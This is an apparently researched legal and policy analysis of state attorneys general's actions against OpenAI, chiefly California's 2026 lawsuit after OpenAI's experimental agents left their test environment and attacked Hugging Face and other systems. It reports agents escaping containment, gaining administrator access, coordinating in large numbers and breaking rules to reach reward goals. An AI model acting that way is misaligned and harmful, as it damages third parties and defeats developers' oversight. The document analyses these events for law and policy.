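The states did not require OpenAI to keep or update its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. In September 2026 the published version was 17 months old and did not mention that the committee now belonged to a separate nonprofit. OpenAI had also promised an update before any model reached a "critical" level of capability. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI then classified its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities without publishing the update.

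In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's frontier AI law and European rules. It is narrower than the Preparedness Framework and covers mainly models released outside the company. It says OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the Preparedness Framework calls for work with outside testers. Under the California law, a developer that breaks its own framework faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so OpenAI has a stronger legal reason to follow the Frontier Governance Framework. Replacing the Preparedness Framework would not by itself breach OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general.

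OpenAI has also taken precautions that neither state required. In August it paused some of Astra's training and testing until it could move the work to more secure systems. In November it began letting four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This resembles the independent testing that 42 attorneys general requested in December 2025. The California and Delaware terms don't prevent OpenAI from ending the arrangement.

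## Investigations of OpenAI after its AI agents attacked outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models left the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The attack was a loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer fails to stop it in time. The attorneys general's 2025 actions had not addressed this kind of incident. OpenAI had not yet put the models on sale, and the harm did not come from a conversation with a customer, so states had to decide whether laws about business conduct also covered what a company's AI did during research.

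### From Alabama's subpoena to California's lawsuit

In August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird wrote to OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who reported harmful conduct, and stop the testing that led to the attack until it could show the testing was safe. Whereas the 2025 joint letters were mostly about chatbots already in use, here the attorneys general asked a developer to suspend part of its research, though the letter could not compel OpenAI to do so.

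The Pennsylvania announcement wrongly described the model as "released" when OpenAI was still testing it. The difference matters legally because a state has an easier consumer protection case when customers have used the product that caused the harm.

On August 24, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall, who had signed the letter, issued the first known state subpoena over the attack. He wanted to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's consumer protection law, according to *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (Gold, 2026).

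California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation by early September. His office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He was also watching whether the rest of the industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. On September 30 he served OpenAI with a subpoena, which he announced in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). This was five days after OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. The pause ended the next day, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

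Baker reported on November 2 that Delaware had also served a subpoena. Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, could use OpenAI's records in a consumer protection case. She also supervises the OpenAI Foundation as a charity, and the records might show whether its directors knew of earlier failures to contain the agents.

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that his suit appeared to be the first by a state over the attack. Iowa's October suit included a count on how OpenAI tests agents, but most of that case concerns ChatGPT users.

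Bonta sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, which was quick for an attorney general. The first state suit against Character.AI came about 15 months after Megan Garcia sued that company. OpenAI's admissions helped, because no state had to prove that the attack happened or whose agents carried it out.

### What Bonta alleges

Bonta sued the Foundation and the company, and allowed for up to 100 more defendants whom he has yet to identify. Unlike Florida's attorney general, he did not sue Sam Altman.

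He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). He also alleges that the models "do not behave predictably". These claims are compatible because a developer can foresee that a dangerous model might attack something if it gets out, without knowing what it will attack.

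According to California Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If Bonta can prove that staff ignored the signs, he will have shown that they knew about the danger and carried on, whereas missed signs would show only that the monitoring was poor.

The complaint also describes attacks on targets other than Hugging Face, including foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. In another incident, agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

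Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the company did say this, the figure is stronger evidence than an outsider's estimate would be. But Bot Mutiny points out that the *Guardian*'s report of the figure does not describe the incidents. Eighty attacks on other organizations would be far worse than 80 cases of an agent opening a website it was not supposed to visit. A company that carefully counts minor incidents could also look worse than one that barely counts them.

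Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of every incident it knew about. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint says OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the September 30 subpoena.

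This allegation is hard to assess from outside. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving that subpoena, and large companies often take months to hand over records in complicated investigations. OpenAI may also have legitimately redacted details that could help someone attack the affected systems. But a list of known incidents should not take months to produce, particularly if OpenAI had already counted them. The lawsuit gives Bonta another way to get the records, since he can now demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

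### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied that Bonta seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI developers have recognized. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the company said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened safeguards across its research systems. It also said it had created a framework for finding and disclosing misalignment, meaning model behavior that departs from the company's instructions or goals.

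OpenAI did not deny the attack or the figure of 80 in this statement. Its published reports are a fair but only partial answer to the accusation of secrecy, because a company chooses what its own reports include, while a subpoena is supposed to remove that choice.

There is good evidence that other developers have had similar problems. On November 12, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under the same California law that Bonta is using. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to Philadelphia police and that another got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The nonprofits' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's attorney general when the state helped lead the December 2025 letter,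 and Tyler Whitmer, who campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring.

The behavior of other companies does not excuse OpenAI's. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most of the industry did not supply radios either, but the court ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is more persuasive as a policy argument, since an order against one company would leave its competitors free to keep testing as they do now.

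### The unfair competition claim

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. It protects the public as well as competitors. Bonta can win by proving any one of the three. He added a separate claim for public nuisance.

| Ground | What California has to prove |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent practice | OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. |
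| Unfair practice | Courts use several tests. A common one weighs the harm a practice causes against the reasons for it. |
| Unlawful practice | OpenAI broke another law in the course of its business. |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI's conduct was a substantial cause of a serious and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. |

Deception is probably the easiest of these to prove. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight. According to Headwaters Wire, he also alleges that the company failed to set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for. A judge could compare those statements with what OpenAI's staff were doing in July. If Hugging Face had to tell the company about an attack that had lasted more than two days, the claim of "constant oversight" is hard to defend.

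OpenAI could argue that hardly anyone chose ChatGPT because of how the company monitors its experiments. That argument would seriously weaken a customer's lawsuit over the same statements, but it would matter less against Bonta, because a state suing under this law does not have to show that anyone relied on a false statement or lost money.

The nonprofits must show that they lost money or property, a requirement California voters imposed on private plaintiffs in 2004. An organization can sometimes meet it by showing that it diverted staff time to deal with the defendant's conduct, but OpenAI will probably contest this. The requirement does not apply to attorneys general, who had the same advantage over private opponents of OpenAI's restructuring. Those opponents struggled to show that they had a right to sue.

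The unfairness argument is more ambitious. Bonta objects that OpenAI puts safeguards on its released models but "deliberately omits or removes" them during training and experiments. OpenAI has a good answer to part of this. To find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, a developer has to test it without the training that makes it refuse, because a refusal reveals little about what the model can do. Attorneys general themselves asked companies in December 2025 to test models before release.

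Bonta's better argument is that a model without its usual safeguards needs stronger containment and closer monitoring. A laboratory can have good reasons to study a dangerous virus and still be at fault for failing to contain it. Under this argument, the case is about the precautions around the test, so California could win without making tests of dangerous capabilities illegal.

### The public nuisance claim

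Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). His nuisance claim does not require proof that the company lied, so it could survive even if a judge found all of OpenAI's safety statements accurate.

California courts have accepted public nuisance claims against companies that sold dangerous products. In 2017 a state appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was hazardous, and they later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 an Orange County judge rejected a nuisance case against opioid manufacturers because the local governments that sued had not proved that misleading marketing led doctors to write inappropriate prescriptions.

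Causation is simpler in the OpenAI case because the company's own agents carried out the attack, with no doctor or other independent person between the company and the harm. It is harder to show that the attack interfered with a right shared by the public, because Hugging Face is one private company, and a burglary at one company's office would not normally be a public nuisance.

Bonta says everyone who depends on an internet-connected system is at risk. He argues in the complaint that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' "unsafe experiments". He made the same point when he announced the suit in the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). A long record of attacks on different organizations would support his argument much better than the Hugging Face attack alone, so he needs the details of the 80 incidents.

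He is also asking the court to consider future harm. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. It also mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build the next generation of models. Courts can act against a nuisance before it does its full damage, but they usually want proof that the harm is likely. Expert warnings about an unprecedented catastrophe may not be enough, and a judge could decide the case based on the attacks that have already occurred.

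Even so, Bonta has brought catastrophic risk into a state enforcement case more directly than any of the suits over ChatGPT users did. Florida's lawyers cited warnings about human extinction to argue that a consumer product was too dangerous. The warnings in California's case are about loss of control, the kind of failure the state says it has already documented.

### The orders California wants

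Bonta wants an injunction to change OpenAI's practices, restitution for people and organizations that lost money, and civil penalties. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls unlawful. For the nuisance claim, he asks for abatement, which for a paint company can mean paying to have lead paint stripped from houses. In OpenAI's case the danger is the way it tests models, so abatement might require much the same changes as the injunction.

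Each defendant faces penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one, each defendant would owe up to $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted each of a million Californians who saw a misleading safety claim, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties under the same law against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The courts in that case had counted individual marketing communications as violations.

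The profits would be difficult to calculate because OpenAI was not selling the experimental models when they attacked Hugging Face. A court would have to estimate how much unsafe testing contributed to the products the company sold later.

The injunction would matter most for AI safety. It could require OpenAI to monitor its experiments more closely or isolate its models better, and OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it disobeyed. The August letter had asked for safer testing, but ignoring it carried no such risk.

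### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act add

California's law on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so it cannot apply to the July attack. The main duties in both laws fall on large frontier developers. Under SB 53, these are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

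| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attorney general can enforce | Publishing a safety framework and following it; publishing reports on new models; reporting critical safety incidents; making no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Publishing safety protocols; reporting safety incidents; making no false statements in required disclosures |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
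| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Both laws mainly require developers to disclose what they do, and neither lets an attorney general block a model because it is too dangerous. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death of 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban.

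Bonta does not appear to rely on SB 53. The caption of his complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on abating public nuisances. He seeks the $2,500 penalty that the Unfair Competition Law allows, not SB 53's $1 million, and neither Boone nor Smalley mentions SB 53 in reporting on the suit. He could still invoke SB 53, because violating it could count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

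SB 53's definitions may explain why he chose older laws. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there are no reports that the attack on Hugging Face hurt anyone. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI could plausibly argue that the attack was serious but fell outside all of these definitions.

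The duty to follow a published framework might fit better. SB 53 requires the framework to cover catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mainly covers models released outside the company. Bonta may find it easier to hold OpenAI to its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which called for the monitoring he says was missing.

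SB 53 also has an exception for false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law has no such general exception, and a court can find a statement deceptive even if the company believed it.

SB 53 makes it harder for a company to avoid deception suits by promising less. Large developers must publish a framework, so they have to make some promises, though these can be vague.

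The law also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to Bonta's office, and he may learn more from one such employee than from redacted letters.

### Whether the 2025 memorandum made a difference

California's Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law would have applied to OpenAI even if Bonta had never reviewed its restructuring. He could bring the same claims against Anthropic or Google, neither of which has such an agreement with the state. The best evidence that states did not need an agreement to investigate is Alabama, where Marshall had none with OpenAI and served his subpoena more than five weeks before Bonta served his September 30 subpoena.

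The California memorandum may have helped less visibly. It gave Bonta's staff regular meetings with OpenAI's executives, which could explain why his staff were involved from the start and how they learned about the 80 incidents. That is only a guess, since a subpoena could have produced the same figure. Bonta still needed subpoenas, which suggests that the memorandum's promise of timely information did not give him what he wanted.

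The memorandum could become more important if California wins. The Foundation is a defendant, and its Safety and Security Committee can already require safety measures at the company. A judge could make that committee responsible for checking that OpenAI follows an order on testing. The court could then rely on the committee's access to the company's models and staff, and the committee would have a legal duty to act where it now mostly has discretion.

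### Whether courts can set technical safety standards

Judges rarely know how to contain an AI agent, and a trial might take place years after the attack, when OpenAI would be testing very different models. A court order to use the best monitoring methods of 2026 could lock in methods that no longer worked. Boone reports that Bonta himself cites OpenAI's research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

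Courts can also throw out orders that are too vague. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to have "reasonable" data security, because the order did not make clear what the company had to do. An order requiring OpenAI to test its models "safely" could fail for the same reason, though a California court would not have to follow the LabMD decision.

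OpenAI can also argue that elected officials have already considered this question. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and let the attorney general sue those that did not. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. A judge who imposed detailed testing rules under nuisance law would come close to creating the duty that Newsom rejected. Bonta would reply that a veto leaves existing law unchanged and that AI companies must obey the same general laws as any other company.

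The objection is weakest against the deception claim, because a judge can find that OpenAI promised more than it delivered without deciding how much monitoring is enough. Courts also regularly decide technical cases, including ones about surgery, aircraft and pollution, by hearing experts from both sides. They do not have to accept an industry's common practice as good enough. That matters here because Johnson reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies mainly rely on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them.

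For the unfairness and nuisance claims, a court could limit how much engineering it has to do by ordering OpenAI to pay for an independent assessor, stop an experiment when monitoring fails, and tell the state within a day of losing control of an agent. These requirements are specific enough to enforce and would still make sense as the technology changed, and the judge could revise them later.

A judge may never have to write such an order, because companies usually settle with attorneys general. In a settlement, the two sides would negotiate the technical terms and ask the court to approve them. The quality of those terms would depend largely on whether Bonta's office understood AI testing well enough to know what to ask for.

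## Attorneys general and federal AI policy

Bonta is suing OpenAI under laws much older than AI, and the eight states that sued in October also rely mainly on general laws. This makes their cases harder for the federal government to stop. Since 2025, the Trump administration and some members of Congress have been trying to preempt (override with federal law) state laws written specifically for AI. Attorneys general fought the first attempts, and in September 2026 many of them asked Congress to regulate AI without preempting state law.

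### The letters against a moratorium

On May 16, 2025, forty attorneys general wrote a letter opposing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Congress was considering as part of a budget bill. The attorneys general of Colorado, New Hampshire, Tennessee and Vermont led the letter (Tennessee Attorney General, 2025). Tennessee's Jonathan Skrmetti, who later helped lead the August letter to chatbot companies, said the states and the federal government together had been "at best, barely enough to protect consumers from Big Tech".

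The Senate voted 99–1 against the ban in July. The North Carolina Department of Justice later said attorneys general had "successfully defeated" it. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reports that state lawmakers from both parties had also rallied against it. The margin suggests that nearly all the ban's supporters had given up on it before the vote, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

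President Trump revived the idea in November, asking Congress to block state AI laws through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill on military policy. On November 25, attorneys general led by those of North Carolina, Utah, New Hampshire and New York sent congressional leaders a second letter. They warned of "disastrous consequences" if AI went unregulated, according to Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block* (2025). They cited scams, inappropriate conversations with children and "delusional generative AI outputs", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Two weeks later, they sent AI companies a letter about such outputs.

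The attorneys general did not object to federal regulation itself, and said they looked forward to working with Congress on "a substantive effort", according to MLex's *State AI law ban would put US behind, AGs tell Congress* (2025). They also pointed to laws states had already passed, including those against AI-generated explicit images, deceptive messages to voters and the use of algorithms to set rents.

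Sources differ on how many attorneys general signed. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* names 36, from 32 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands. Reuters reported 35 states and the District, which counts the three territories as states. Connecticut's attorney general announced 37. The law firm Cohen Seglias, in *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*, wrote that 17 states had not joined, but listed 18. Connecticut's 37 and the law firm's 17 would both be right if 33 states had signed, but both lists put the number of states at 32.

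Several of the absent states opposed preemption separately. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, warned in his own letter, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, that a long ban covering AI "in all contexts" could give companies immunity when they used AI to cause harm. His objection leaves some room for a shorter, narrower ban.

### What the executive order can do

Congress had not passed a ban on state AI laws when Trump signed an executive order about them on December 11, 2025. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he complained that companies faced a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", that some states were forcing ideological bias into AI models, and that some state laws applied outside the state. He also gave federal officials several instructions.

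| Instruction | Possible effect on state law | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. | A court could strike down a law. | The department needs a ground in the Constitution or federal law, and a judge decides. |
| The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. | The task force gets a list of targets. | The list does not change any state's law. |
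| Commerce must deny certain broadband funds to states with listed laws, and other agencies must consider similar conditions on their grants. | A state might repeal a law, or agree not to enforce it, to keep the money. | Agencies can impose only conditions that Congress has allowed. |
| The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. | A federal rule could displace state disclosure laws. | Congress gave the FCC power over communications, which may not cover AI models. |
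| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal law preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. | Companies could cite the explanation in court. | A policy statement does not bind judges. |
| White House advisers must propose a national law. | Congress could preempt state AI laws directly. | Congress has to pass it. |

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025), described the order as an attempt to establish federal supremacy over state AI regulation. An executive order cannot achieve that by itself, because it is an instruction to the president's own officials. The federal law that the Constitution makes supreme over state law consists of the Constitution itself, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations that agencies issue with authority from Congress. A company that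 broke a state AI law the day after the order was issued could not have used the order as a defense, although Inside Investigator reported that Trump had forbidden states to regulate AI.

A 2023 Supreme Court decision also makes the task force's arguments about interstate commerce harder to win. The Court rejected a challenge to a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the farmers affected were in other states. A state law is therefore not unconstitutional just because it changes how companies behave elsewhere. The federal government would have a better case against a state that favored its own companies.

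Withholding money may be a more effective threat. The broadband program has $42 billion for internet access, and the order applies to what remains after states have paid to build networks. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without authority from Congress, and a state could make the same argument here. But a lawsuit takes time, and a governor who needs the money might prefer to give in. The order suggests that states could keep some grants by signing a binding agreement not to enforce a disputed law. An attorney general could then be unable to enforce that law even though the legislature had not repealed it.

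The order exempts child safety only in its instructions for the proposed national law, which must not preempt state child safety protections. It places no such restriction on the task force, which could challenge a state child safety law if it found legal grounds.

Disclosure laws are among the state laws most at risk from Trump's order. It directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information, and the proposed FCC standard would override conflicting disclosure rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both written to address catastrophic risk, depend on disclosure, so the order threatens them more than the older laws attorneys general have used against chatbots.

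### Why general laws are harder to displace

Trump's order targets "State AI laws". A consumer protection law that applies to car dealers, hospitals and AI companies does not fit that description. According to Zweifel-Keegan, all eight October suits rest on such laws. To stop those suits, a federal official would have to argue that AI companies deserve an exemption from rules that every other business follows.

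Courts also generally presume that Congress did not mean to displace states' traditional powers unless it made that purpose clear. Protecting consumers and supervising charities are traditional state powers. The federal FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, has coexisted with similar state laws for decades.

This protection has limits. In the 1980s attorneys general wrote joint guidelines on misleading airline advertisements and tried to enforce them through general consumer protection laws. The Supreme Court stopped them in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), because Congress had barred states from enforcing any law "relating to" airlines' rates, routes or services. An equally broad ban on state laws relating to AI models could end many of the suits against OpenAI, even though the statutes behind them don't mention AI.

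The wording of a federal law would therefore strongly affect which state claims survive. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that a ban on extra state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked patients' lawsuits over the devices' safety. If Congress used that wording for AI testing, California's public nuisance claim would be more likely to be blocked than its deception claim. A court order under nuisance law could require OpenAI to test its models differently, which looks like a state requirement, whereas an order under deception law could require only that the company tell the truth about its testing.

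The terms of OpenAI's restructuring are probably even harder to displace. They rest partly on the duties of a nonprofit's directors under Delaware law, which Congress rarely interferes with. The California memorandum is also a signed agreement. Three years after the airline advertising case, the Supreme Court ruled in *American Airlines v. Wolens* that the same federal law did not stop passengers from suing an airline for breaking its own promises. Bonta could make a similar argument if OpenAI broke the memorandum, though a judge might see an agreement with a state as closer to regulation than a passenger's contract is. The memorandum covers only OpenAI, however, whereas SB 53 covers every large frontier developer.

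### The federal challenges in Colorado and Minnesota

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, over a law against "algorithmic discrimination". The law required anyone developing or using AI for decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions to make disclosures and prevent discrimination. On April 24, the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) notes this seemed to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order.

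The department argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The Colorado law required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their systems affected people of different races and sexes, but allowed some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Because this argument depends on the Constitution, the department could have made it without Trump's order, but the order made such challenges a priority.

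Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). Federal pressure may have contributed, but Weiser had already told Congress in 2025 that the law had "much room for improvement" and had asked the state legislature to change it.

In July, xAI also sued Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison over a state law against "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in images. Companies that let users do this face penalties of up to $500,000, even if they did not know what a user was doing, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). xAI says it already forbids such images of real people without their consent, and argues that the law violates the First Amendment.

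The Justice Department filed a statement in that case on August 18. The department argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry, but it did not say whether the judge should block the law. The filing was more cautious than the department's attempt to join the Colorado case. A ban on undressing people without their consent is also a much less attractive target for the administration than a law it can call ideological.

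Both cases concern statutes written for AI, and xAI sued in both before the federal government became involved. The department has not tried to join OpenAI's defense in the October suits.

### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress could preempt state AI laws, which the executive order cannot do. On January 28, 2026, a coalition of groups asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws for a limited period while it prepared a national framework, according to the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The coalition presented this request as narrower than the earlier ten-year ban. Later proposals offered federal safety rules in return for preemption.

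In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

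The phrase "targeting the development" would probably cover SB 53. It is a poor fit for Florida's claims about misleading advertising, because those concern what OpenAI told customers. Whether it covers California's suit over the Hugging Face attack would be disputed, because Bonta is using general laws but wants a court to change how OpenAI develops its models.

Meanwhile, the White House was discussing a different deal, in which Congress would limit some state AI laws and the administration would support children's online safety legislation. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) described the negotiations on June 12, the day New York served its subpoena on OpenAI. There was no agreement or bill text at that point. Such a deal could help the children whom attorneys general worry about most and still weaken state oversight of frontier AI.

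By September, Senate negotiators were considering a much stronger federal role. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. No attorney general can block a model, so a state that cared mainly about catastrophic risk might reasonably accept losing its own AI laws, provided the final law kept the federal power to block models and an agency was willing to use it.

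### Federal and state investigators

Federal and state officials have investigated some of the same companies despite the administration's hostility to state AI laws. On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots and children: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Seventeen days earlier, 44 attorneys general had written to all of them except Snap, counting Google as part of Alphabet and Instagram as part of Meta.

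The FTC asked how the companies tested chatbots for harm to children, made money from users' engagement, enforced age limits and used the personal information people shared. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies must answer, as they must answer a state's investigative subpoena. The FTC usually publishes a report after such a study, but it can also use what it learns to open an enforcement case.

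The timing shows that states were not acting against federal policy when they investigated harm to children. But the attorneys general did not necessarily prompt the FTC. Both were responding to news that summer about chatbots and children, and the FTC needed time to prepare detailed questions for seven companies.

In 2026 the FTC also opened an inquiry into safety incidents at AI companies. Alabama, California and Delaware served subpoenas on OpenAI that year over the Hugging Face attack. Parallel investigations can waste effort, since a company may have to produce similar records several times. But they also make a weak investigation less damaging, because another office can continue if one gives up or settles for too little.

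The Justice Department announced a second AI task force in November 2026. Trump had ordered the first to challenge state laws. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the new one coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and works with the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which the president had announced in October. Unlike state attorneys general, the department can bring criminal charges under federal computer crime law. But because the task force was set up to police misuse, it may concentrate on people who use AI to commit crimes rather than on incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which began with a developer's own test.

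### The letter of September 23, 2026

Twenty-six attorneys general wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House and Senate on September 23, 2026, asking them to regulate AI immediately. They released the letter the next day. New York's Letitia James led the group, according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026).

The 26 were the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) leaves New York out of its count and mentions it separately. The names match those in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026).

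The attorneys general wrote that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security". Their main evidence was the attack on Hugging Face, which they said would probably have been a crime if a person had carried it out. They added that Anthropic, Meta and at least one Chinese developer had since reported similar incidents.

They also accused OpenAI of playing down what had happened. The company first described a few agents going "to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". Outside researchers then found that more than 1,200 of its agents had worked together on more complex projects as early as May. According to the letter, OpenAI did not disclose its agents' takeover of a German wiki until after news reports about it.

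The attorneys general called the agents' behavior a direct result of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a goal and penalizes it for failing. If the reward depends only on the result, a model can learn to break rules to get it. The attorneys general said the industry had known about this problem for years. Their explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because developers can also penalize a model for using forbidden methods. To do that, developers first have to notice those methods, which is difficult when hundreds of agents are working at once.

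The letter quotes people inside the industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that confidence in safety must limit how fast companies scale up their systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. That figure is one researcher's judgment that nobody can test. It supports a request to Congress better than it would support a lawsuit, because legislators can act on a serious possibility without proving that harm is likely.

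The attorneys general said that any federal law must include:

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and using consistent benchmarks
- government investigations of AI incidents, with public findings
- safety leaders who can make critical decisions "unburdened by profit maximization"
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence
- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules

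They also asked for safeguards against anticompetitive behavior, Connecticut Daily Intel reports.

The request about safety leaders resembles the mission-only rule that Bonta and Kathy Jennings, who both signed the letter, had imposed on OpenAI's safety decisions. Congress could apply such a rule to every frontier developer, including those that never had a nonprofit for a state to supervise. Government investigations with public findings would provide the information that Bonta says he has struggled to get from OpenAI by subpoena.

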